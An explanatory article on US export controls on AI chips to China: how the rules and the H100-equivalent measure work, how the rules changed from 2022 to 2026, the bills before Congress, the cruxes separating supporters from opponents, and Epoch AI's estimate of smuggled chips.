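# AI chip export controls: the factual disagreements behind the debate, and the evidence on each

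## What do the controls restrict, and what is the argument about?

Export controls on AI chips are US rules that limit which computing chips, and which machines for making them, companies may sell to certain foreign buyers. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues and enforces the rules. A company that wants to ship a restricted item applies to BIS for a licence. BIS reviews the application under a published policy, which may be a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse by default, or "case-by-case review", meaning they judge each application on its facts. BIS issued the first broad set of AI chip rules in October 2022 and has changed them every year since. Most changes tightened the rules, but some in 2025 and early 2026 allowed more chips to be sold.

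The rules also apply to companies outside the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory inside them. The foreign direct product rule brings these firms under US law by extending BIS's authority to goods that foreign factories make with American software or equipment.

### The parts of an AI chip

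Today's AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor works through its instructions a few at a time, so it does this arithmetic slowly. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs for video games, but its data-centre GPUs now have little to do with games and dominate the AI market. AMD, Google and China's Huawei are among the makers of rival chips. The total computing power available for AI is called "compute". Developers use it for training, which sets the numbers in a model's tables, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users.

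An AI chip is an assembly of several parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon at its centre, does the arithmetic. Factories called fabs print the die's circuits with lithography machines, and finer printing lets the die do more arithmetic per watt. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around the die hold the model's numbers and feed them to it. If the memory is slow, the die sits idle. Advanced packaging joins the pieces on one base with very dense wiring. A country that can print good logic dies still needs HBM and advanced packaging to make AI chips. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips working together, so the speed of the links between them also matters.

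### Four things to restrict

The best-known control covers finished chips. BIS bases its limit on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. So do some slower chips that are fast for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine them to get around the limit.

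BIS presumes it will deny licences for chips well above the limit. In January 2026, its notice in the Federal Register (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received, and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

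The opening applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a subsidiary in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

A separate rule has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. Before then, a Chinese chip designer could buy HBM stacks from South Korea and mount them beside its own logic dies. The rule covers stacks exported on their own, while memory already mounted in a finished chip falls under the rule for finished chips.

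The controls also restrict chipmaking equipment, which limits China's ability to produce its own compute later rather than its access to compute now. These limits are as old as those on chips. A later BIS text, republished on FR Tracker, describes the October 2022 rule as having two parts, one for advanced chips and supercomputers and the other for manufacturing equipment. BIS has since added more types of machine, and it also restricts even fairly ordinary goods if they are going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron, have their own controls, which differ from the American ones in some details.

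Besides buying chips or making them itself, a Chinese company can design a chip and pay TSMC to manufacture it. BIS blocks most of this route by requiring the foundry to presume that an advanced logic die is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved the designer. The foundry can rebut this presumption only in certain ways, which BIS narrowed further in November 2026 based on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

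TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company barred from buying a top Nvidia chip could also rent remote access to one located outside China. Megaspeed International filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Export law was hard to apply to this practice because it governs the movement of goods, and the rented chips stayed where they were.

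The November 2026 rule avoids this difficulty by attaching its condition to the shipment of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for local customers and then switch them to Chinese ones. Separately, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from the lawful supply chain.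 Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from that requirement if the seller reports the transaction.

The rule's effect on data centres already renting to Chinese firms is less clear. The data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster, a law firm with clients in the industry, calls several of BIS's statements about the legal status of past rentals contestable.

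### The H100-equivalent

Debates about the controls run on totals: how many chips China bought, smuggled, rented or made. Adding up different chips needs a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Analysts get it by division:

H100e of a chip = TPP of the chip ÷ TPP of an H100

An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). The November 2026 threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small number compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that leading AI developers use for training. The January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip is equivalent to about 1.3 H100s.

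The H100e unit leaves out memory, and Nvidia's H20 is the standard example. Nvidia designed this chip for the Chinese market to stay under the US limit. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, for a TPP of about 2,370, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. But its memory is better than the H100's. It holds 96 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80, and reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350.

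Memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed for running a model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read all the model's numbers from memory once. The H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 produces tokens faster despite having 0.15 of the H100's rated arithmetic speed. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each pass through memory then produces a token for every user and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. Training depends heavily on arithmetic and on the links between chips, so the H20's low rating is a better guide to its training performance than to its speed at running models.

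The H200 counts as exactly 1 H100e because its rated arithmetic speed is the same as the H100's, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it about 40 per cent faster. Estimates in H100e measure only rated arithmetic speed, so they are a poorer guide to how many people a country's chips could serve.

### How the rules changed

The history is partly a contest between BIS's thresholds and Nvidia's product designers, and after 2024 it is also a contest inside Washington.

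- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted AI chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the speed of links to other chips, along with equipment for advanced chipmaking. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic and slowed the links.
- 17 October 2023: BIS dropped the test for link speed, which put the A800 and H800 under control, and added the test for speed per area of silicon. Nvidia responded with the H20.
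- 2 December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries, and put controls on the weights (the trained numbers) of some AI models.
- April 2025: The Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, on the grounds of its memory and link bandwidth. This in effect banned it.
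- May 2025: BIS dropped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a different regime in its place.
- July and August 2025: The administration reversed course on the H20 and agreed to license sales, with 15 per cent of the revenue going to the US government.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The BIS rule that put the decision into effect came out on 15 January 2026.
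- November 2026: BIS issued the rule on overseas data centres. It filed the text on 16 November, a day after the date on its own press release, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had stayed on the books, unenforced, for a year and a half. Public comment runs until 19 January 2027.

Permission to sell has not led to many sales. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Beijing also limits what Chinese companies may buy.

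BIS normally drafts such rules itself and then circulates them, but in its press release, BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, who called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of standing in the way of action on Megaspeed. People with access to much the same government information were on different sides.

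### Bills before Congress

The rules above are all regulations, which an administration can rewrite in a few months. Several bills would put parts of them into statute. None was law at the start of December 2026, but three were close to becoming law.

The MATCH Act would press allied governments to match American limits on chipmaking equipment and would close gaps in the rules on servicing machines that China already has. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) advanced it on 22 April 2026. The vote was 36 to 8, according to *MATCH Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us.

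To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would oblige Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad, within a year of becoming law, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, works through the text that the same committee passed in March. Commerce would choose between location checks, in which the chip answers a signal and the delay gives a rough distance, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" is weaker than "random", since an owner who expects an inspector can move the evidence first. The objection seems right for inspections but has less force if Commerce chooses location checks.

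The Remote Access Security Act would extend the export control statute to renting chips, whereas the November rule covers renting only by regulating chip sales. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* entry. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee the next day, and the bill tracker BillTrack50 lists no later action.

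The AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill, now contains language on remote access, Faisal reported on 4 December, drawing on Bloomberg. The bill would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal also reported that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report of 3 December on his support. Negotiators had by then softened the MATCH Act, and ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines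 in China. An earlier version would have banned this work outright.

### What the controls are for

Whether the controls work depends on what they are supposed to do, and US officials have given several answers.

One aim of the controls is military. The BIS text on FR Tracker justifies the 2022 rule by citing military and security uses of AI, among them electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, jamming and mass surveillance. Another aim is to slow China's AI developers in general, whoever their customers are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November rule's intention to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The conditions in the January 2026 rule are meant to keep China's computing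 capability from overtaking that of the United States, which is compatible with selling China many chips.

The equipment controls aim to keep China dependent on foreign chips. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of the machines in the MATCH Act that without them "China can't make their own chips". The United States also has a commercial aim, which conflicts with restricting exports. The November press release commits the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued to President Trump that selling abroad helps American companies hold off Chinese rivals.

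The same evidence can count as success under one of these aims and failure under another. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers bring 20,000 advanced chips into China each year. If the aim is to keep such chips from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, the controls have probably failed, because an army could do a lot with a few thousand. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from matching American ones in training the largest models, the controls can still succeed despite the smuggling. If the aim is to keep Chinese customers buying from Nvidia, the number of smuggled chips hardly matters, and the relevant measure is how many customers have switched to Huawei.

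### Cruxes, facts and values

A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would change their view of the policy. Bringing up a belief often doesn't make it a crux.

Some of the disagreements that the debate depends on are factual. There is a true answer to how many restricted chips entered China last year, even if nobody knows it, and to how far Chinese models trail American ones on a given test. Claims about the future are also factual, as are counterfactual claims about what would have happened without the controls, although no record can show how many chips Huawei would have made if Nvidia had sold freely in China.

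Other disagreements are about values, and better data would not settle them. Two people may agree that the controls cost American companies $10 billion a year and delay Chinese AI by six months, and still disagree on whether the delay is worth the money. They may also differ on how much harm to Chinese hospitals and universities is acceptable in order to hamper the PLA, or how much risk of conflict to accept.

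In practice, disagreements about facts and values are mixed together. Someone who calls the controls a failure may mean that many chips get through, which is a factual claim, or that the policy was wrong to begin with, which is a value judgment. They may also believe the first mainly because they believe the second. One test is to ask whether they would change their mind if the facts turned out differently. If an opponent cites heavy smuggling but would still oppose the controls if there were none, their position depends on something else. The same is true of a supporter who cites China's shortage of chips but would back the controls just as firmly if China had plenty.

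## Which factual beliefs separate supporters from opponents?

The argument for export controls runs in steps, from a rule about chips to a safer or stronger United States, and each step is a factual claim that could be false. Short names help to keep them apart:

- Supply: controls reduce the compute China gets, even after counting the chips it smuggles, rents and makes for itself.
- Capability: less compute leaves China with weaker AI, or with too few chips to use good AI widely.
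- Stakes: that difference matters to armies or economies.
- Timing: it matters soon, before China can make enough advanced chips of its own.
- Cost: the gain is larger than the lost sales, the push that controls give to Chinese industry, and the damage to relations with Beijing.

The case for controls fails if any of the five claims is false, so someone can think each claim is likely and still doubt the whole case. For example, if they give each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

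That arithmetic is a little unfair to supporters. Most of the claims can be partly true. Controls might cut China's compute by a third or by nine-tenths, for example. A one-in-three chance of a very large benefit can also justify a modest cost. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, reasoned roughly this way in 2022, when he worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Some colleagues were certain that AI would keep improving as developers added compute, a pattern known as the scaling laws. McGuire thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee", as he told his colleague Sebastian Mallaby in a 2026 podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. They all backed the controls anyway, because they judged the return to be "very positive, no matter what". This reasoning depends mostly on the claim that controls cost little. If that is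 true, moderate confidence in the other claims is enough.

### Tighten everything

McGuire and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, accept all five claims. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged Washington to refuse China both advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In January he had compared H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

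Anthropic and McGuire want much the same policy but rely on different versions of the timing claim. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the opportunity is short because AI increasingly helps to build the next AI, so whoever has more compute now will find better algorithms sooner. It thinks the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the routes through smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). McGuire says his thinking never depended on a sudden takeoff of that kind. He holds that a bigger lead is always better. Good evidence that AI will improve gradually would therefore weaken Anthropic's case considerably but McGuire's hardly at all.

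Anthropic and McGuire both concede that the supply claim is only partly true. Anthropic calls China's evasion of the controls "an open secret", and McGuire told Mallaby that a Chinese lab could lawfully train its next model entirely on American companies' clouds. They conclude that the rules need tightening, while opponents conclude from the same leaks that the rules can't work. The two sides therefore disagree about how much enforcement could reduce the leaks, and with what tradeoffs. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the United States could reduce chip smuggling to "negligible levels" if it had the political will. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who also supports controls, set a more modest goal in the same article, saying that evasion should be costly, risky and limited in scale.

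### Sell enough to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the fullest public case for this view in April 2026, in an argument with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He treats the danger from compute as a threshold that China has already crossed. He said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that finds security holes in software, took only a "fairly mundane amount" of compute to train, and that China has that much. He added that China also has plenty of energy, so it can make up for older chips by linking more of them together.

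Patel replied that there is no threshold, because every extra chip lets a Chinese lab train a somewhat better model or run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. If danger rises steadily with compute, every sale to China adds to the security risk, but if it levels off at an amount of compute China already has, further sales add little.

The rest of Huang's case is about developers' dependence on Nvidia. Programmers who write for its chips use its software platform, CUDA, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. "These ecosystems are hard to replace," Huang said. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argues that as long as those developers build on Nvidia, their models will run best on American hardware in India, Africa and the Middle East, but that if they have to build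 on Huawei's chips, their models will help Huawei sell there.

Patel objected that Chinese rivals flourished even though Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and that American labs, including Anthropic, already run their models on several kinds of chip. Huang answered that switching computing platforms is much harder than switching cars. Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to keep China loyal if China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people take the second-best product when they can't get the best. That explains why customers would come back to Nvidia, but it doesn't show that selling to them leaves Chinese AI no stronger. Huang didn't insist that it would, saying "of course we’re going to send them compute. So what?" His position therefore depends on the commercial and strategic gains outweighing the harm of strengthening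 Chinese AI.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also argued in July 2025 that selling the H20 would blunt Huawei's attempt to gain global market share, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). That December, days after Trump agreed to H200 sales, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips". Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) adds that he signalled uncertainty about whether the approach would work.

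ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode of a podcast on Chinese technology policy, asks how "addicted" (Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's word) China is willing to become to American chips, and whether Washington could use that dependence later. *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argues that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence. FDD (2026), testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls such dependence a myth. Beijing's reluctance to buy supports these critics on dependence, but it also makes their opposition to licensed sales somewhat less urgent, since chips that China refuses add nothing to its compute.

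### Controls backfire or cannot work

Marco Macchiavelli, who teaches finance at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, calls the controls a "self-inflicted wound" in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a written debate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He argues that they make China more independent and so reduce Washington's leverage over it. He also cites research by Crosignani and colleagues, who found that American suppliers lost revenue, profit and stock-market value once controls covered their Chinese customers, because they couldn't easily find other buyers.

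That research supports Macchiavelli's argument about lost sales. His claim that controls push China towards independence has much less evidence behind it. He says there is "little to no empirical evidence" on the size of such effects, and relies on anecdotes such as Huawei's 2023 phone with advanced chips. His opponents in the debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS, accept that controls spur some Chinese innovation. But they argue that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency began before the current controls, and that China's progress should be compared with how fast it would have advanced without them.

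Huang also belongs partly in this camp. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" because Chinese companies were turning to local suppliers, according to the German broadcaster DW. He uses the backfire argument as a reason to sell chips, while Macchiavelli mainly wants to keep trade going and protect American intellectual property.

Mallaby supported the controls in a 2022 Washington Post essay, but by 2026 he thought they were hard to enforce and no longer believed the stakes claim as Silicon Valley understood it. A law firm that wants to use a new model, for example, must first get its clients' consent, secure their data and sign several agreements. If that is typical, a country a few months behind on models could make up for the delay by deploying them faster. McGuire drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if China deploys models faster, having equally good models would still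 leave the United States behind, so it needs the technical lead even more.

### Control equipment more than chips

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that chip controls are hastening China's rise. It wants the US to focus on working with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment, which it calls "far more effective" than "blanket restrictions on chip exports" (ITIF 2025).

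On this view, a ban on American chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, while a ban on advanced chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can get made for them. Someone who believes this can support sales to China by Nvidia but oppose sales by the Dutch toolmaker ASML. McGuire told Mallaby that five companies, all in the United States, the Netherlands or Japan, make the vast majority of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, so a few governments can enforce a ban on the machines.

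Many people who want tighter chip controls agree that equipment controls are important. Sanders calls enforcing the equipment rules "the most important step" and still wants chip controls. McGuire (2025), in written testimony to Congress, describes advanced chips as China's largest strategic dependency on the United States and its allies, and notes that China spent $385 billion on importing semiconductors of all kinds in 2024, more than it spent on oil. They see the equipment rules as protecting a dependency that already exists. The remaining question is how much chip controls add, which depends on the timing claim. Anyone who expects the next two years to be decisive can't rely on equipment controls alone.

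### The Chinese government's view

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". That charge is about American motives, so it would apply even if all five claims were true. It would arguably be stronger in that case, since a policy that held China back would be a better example of hegemony than one that failed.

Stan summarises more specific complaints from Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei wants China's cooperation in slowing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao's point about commercial interests is fair, and it also applies to Nvidia, which wants to regain its Chinese market.

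Beijing's conduct is harder to interpret than its statements. The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing has discouraged state-linked firms from adopting the H200, which is consistent with valuing self-reliance above the extra compute. But executives at Chinese AI companies often say they are short of chips. Anthropic quotes one who called the impact of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and suggests that Chinese officials who describe the controls as futile are trying to influence policy in Washington. Anthropic chose its quotations to make a case, but the executives have little obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in front of their investors, unless they hope to get the rules loosened.

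The table sets the positions against the five claims, with a finding that ought to trouble each.

| Position | Holders | Claims it denies or doubts | A finding that should trouble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten everything | McGuire, Amodei | None | Chinese models keep pace for years on a small fraction of American compute |
| Sell enough to keep China dependent | Huang, Sacks | Capability (Huang thinks China has enough compute already) and cost | Chinese companies move to Huawei even when Nvidia is free to sell to them |
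| Controls backfire or cannot work | Macchiavelli, Mallaby | Cost (Macchiavelli); supply and stakes (Mallaby) | Chinese chipmaking would have grown as fast without controls, and enforcement sharply cuts the leaks |
| Control equipment more than chips | ITIF | Cost, for chip controls only | China makes advanced chips in volume with its own machines |
| Controls are an attempt at hegemony | China's commerce ministry | None in particular; it rejects the aim | Probably none |

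### How to test whether a belief is a crux

A short calculation can measure how much of a crux a belief is. Suppose a person gives probability c to a belief, such as "selling Nvidia chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology for ten years". Let a be their support for a policy, from 0 to 1, if they learned the belief was true, and b their support if they learned it was false. Their support today should be the average of the two, weighted by probability, which is ca + (1 − c)b.

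If the belief proves true, their support moves by (1 − c)|a − b|; if it proves false, by c|a − b|.

Expected change = c × (1 − c)|a − b| + (1 − c) × c|a − b| = 2c(1 − c)|a − b|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of sign. In an invented example, someone's support for selling H200s is 0.8 if sales create dependence (a) and 0.3 if they don't (b), and they give dependence a 50 per cent chance (c). The expected change is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their support is 0.55 today, and learning the answer will move it up or down by 0.25. A second person has the same a and b but gives dependence only a 5 per cent chance, so the expected change is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.05. This person is almost sure of the answer, so they don't expect to learn much from research.

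The formula gives a large result only when the person is unsure of the fact and the answer matters to their view of the policy. If a equals b, the result is zero, however unsure they are.

McGuire's remark that the controls were worth having "no matter what" suggests that he would have supported them about as strongly whether or not the scaling laws held, so the scaling laws weren't much of a crux for him in 2022. Huang's opposition may likewise depend little on whether chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Pressed on whether Nvidia would lose China in the end anyway, he answered, "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?" This suggests he would want to sell even if the sales didn't create lasting dependence. Sacks's public doubts suggest that the belief about dependence matters more to him.

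The test can undervalue a question when both sides are confident. A third person with the same a and b but a 95 per cent belief in dependence would have support of about 0.78, compared with about 0.33 for the person at 5 per cent. Each expects to move by only 0.05 on learning the truth, yet the truth would close the whole gap between them, because one of them is badly wrong. So a question can seem nearly worthless to each side separately and still be the best one for them to investigate together. Evidence also rarely settles a question completely. A study that raised the first person's c from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise their support only from 0.55 to 0.65.

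The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a method of this kind in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and that they expected to change their views the most. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point, and most of their disagreement was about the longer run.

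*Recursive Self-Denial*, a note published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, names one belief as fundamental: whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Rhodium then estimates the compute gap between the United States and China under a looser policy and a tighter one. Under strict enforcement, China's success in expanding its own chip production has the largest effect on the gap by the end of the decade. These estimates are based on scenarios, so they don't show how far any particular supporter or opponent would change position on learning the answers to these questions.

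In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) judges the controls by China's chipmaking capability, the sophistication of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. A project on the Institute's model could use the same measures. Market share is relevant to Huang's fear that Chinese hardware will spread through the developing world, while the quality of Chinese models is more directly relevant to Anthropic's case.

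### Disagreements that are not about facts

In the formula, c is a belief about the world, while a and b depend partly on what a person values, including how much risk they will accept. When Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, Huang called the comparison "lousy" and accused him of arguing from extremes. Their disagreement is partly factual, since nobody yet knows how much damage a model can do. But even if both men put the chance of Chinese-trained AI causing a disaster in the next five years at 2 per cent, one might think that risk justifies giving up a market worth tens of billions of dollars, while the other might disagree because a country that reasoned this way would never sell anything.

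Whether to slow a rival at all is another question of this kind. McGuire wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can for as long as it can. Anthropic's reason is narrower. It says that democracies, rather than the Chinese Communist Party, should set the rules for powerful AI, and that it doesn't want to undermine the Chinese people. Macchiavelli wants to keep the economic benefits of trade with China while protecting American intellectual property. China's commerce ministry thinks Washington has no right to hold the country back.

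The value of trade raises the question of who should bear the losses from the controls. Huang asked Patel why the chip industry should lose a whole market "so that you could benefit another layer", meaning the companies that make models. That complaint would remain even if the controls were good for the country as a whole. Girishankar and Borman object to the government licensing sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, because it makes a security measure "transactional rather than principled". Someone who sees export licences as something to bargain with won't share that objection.

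Of these disagreements, the one over cooperating with China on AI safety mixes facts and values the most. Mallaby argues that in 2022 the United States had to choose between two threats, China getting powerful AI or terrorists and rogue states getting it, and that treating China as the enemy made it harder to recruit China against the second. McGuire replied that Beijing would not have cooperated in good faith, since it sees arms control as a tool that America used to defeat the Soviet Union, and that managing AI jointly would be far riskier than a large American lead. Whether Beijing would have cooperated is a factual question, though it can no longer be tested. Mallaby's evidence that it might have comes from a trip to China, where he heard that academics and company heads were debating how to keep AI models in line with human intentions. How much an American lead is worth, compared with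 a joint effort against terrorists, is a value judgement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk that his support for controls and his fear of a race "aren’t really opposed", because the race he fears is one between evenly matched countries. Anthropic predicts that China will engage more seriously when the United States is far ahead. Huang expects the opposite because he thinks treating China as an enemy has kept American and Chinese researchers from talking. McGuire offered one precedent for combining rivalry with cooperation: during the Cold War, the United States quietly worked with Moscow on the code locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon. But both countries already had large arsenals by then, so the precedent is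 weak evidence about whether a country will cooperate with a rival that is trying to keep it behind.

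## How many restricted chips are smuggled into China?

The supply claim, that controls leave China with less compute, is wrong if enough restricted chips get in anyway. Some are smuggled, meaning they are moved into China in breach of US rules. Renting chips in a data centre abroad isn't smuggling, even when the customer is Chinese. Prosecutors and analysts call the step at which chips leave the lawful supply chain "diversion". It often happens in a third country, after a sale that looked legal.

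There is no official count. Analysts work from indictments, newspaper investigations and customs records, which each cover only part of the trade. The fullest public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its middle figure is about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. The estimate covers only chips and servers that physically entered the country, so it excludes any loose memory stacks that went into Huawei's chips.

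### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips reaching Chinese buyers.

The supply-chain estimate starts with a database of 12 alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, which excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power, while the smallest involves a student with six older Nvidia chips.

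The larger case, at 141,000 H100 equivalents, involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder and two associates of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia hardware. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites had found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 chips as 111,000 H100 equivalents.

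Some of these chips may never have reached China. The missing Megaspeed chips may have been somewhere Nvidia didn't look, so Epoch AI lets the number that arrived vary from 0 to 50,000. For Super Micro it allows anything from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it. It also assumes that the reporting as a whole is about 80 per cent accurate. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the result:

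(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 150,000 H100e

The next adjustment is much larger, and it raises the estimate. Most smuggling probably never comes to light, so Epoch AI divides by a detection rate, the share of diverted compute that appears in an indictment or a news report. Its median estimate of that rate is about 25 per cent, and 150,000 ÷ 0.25 is 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random. The simulation's median is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

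The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 H100e reached China | Total if about 150,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

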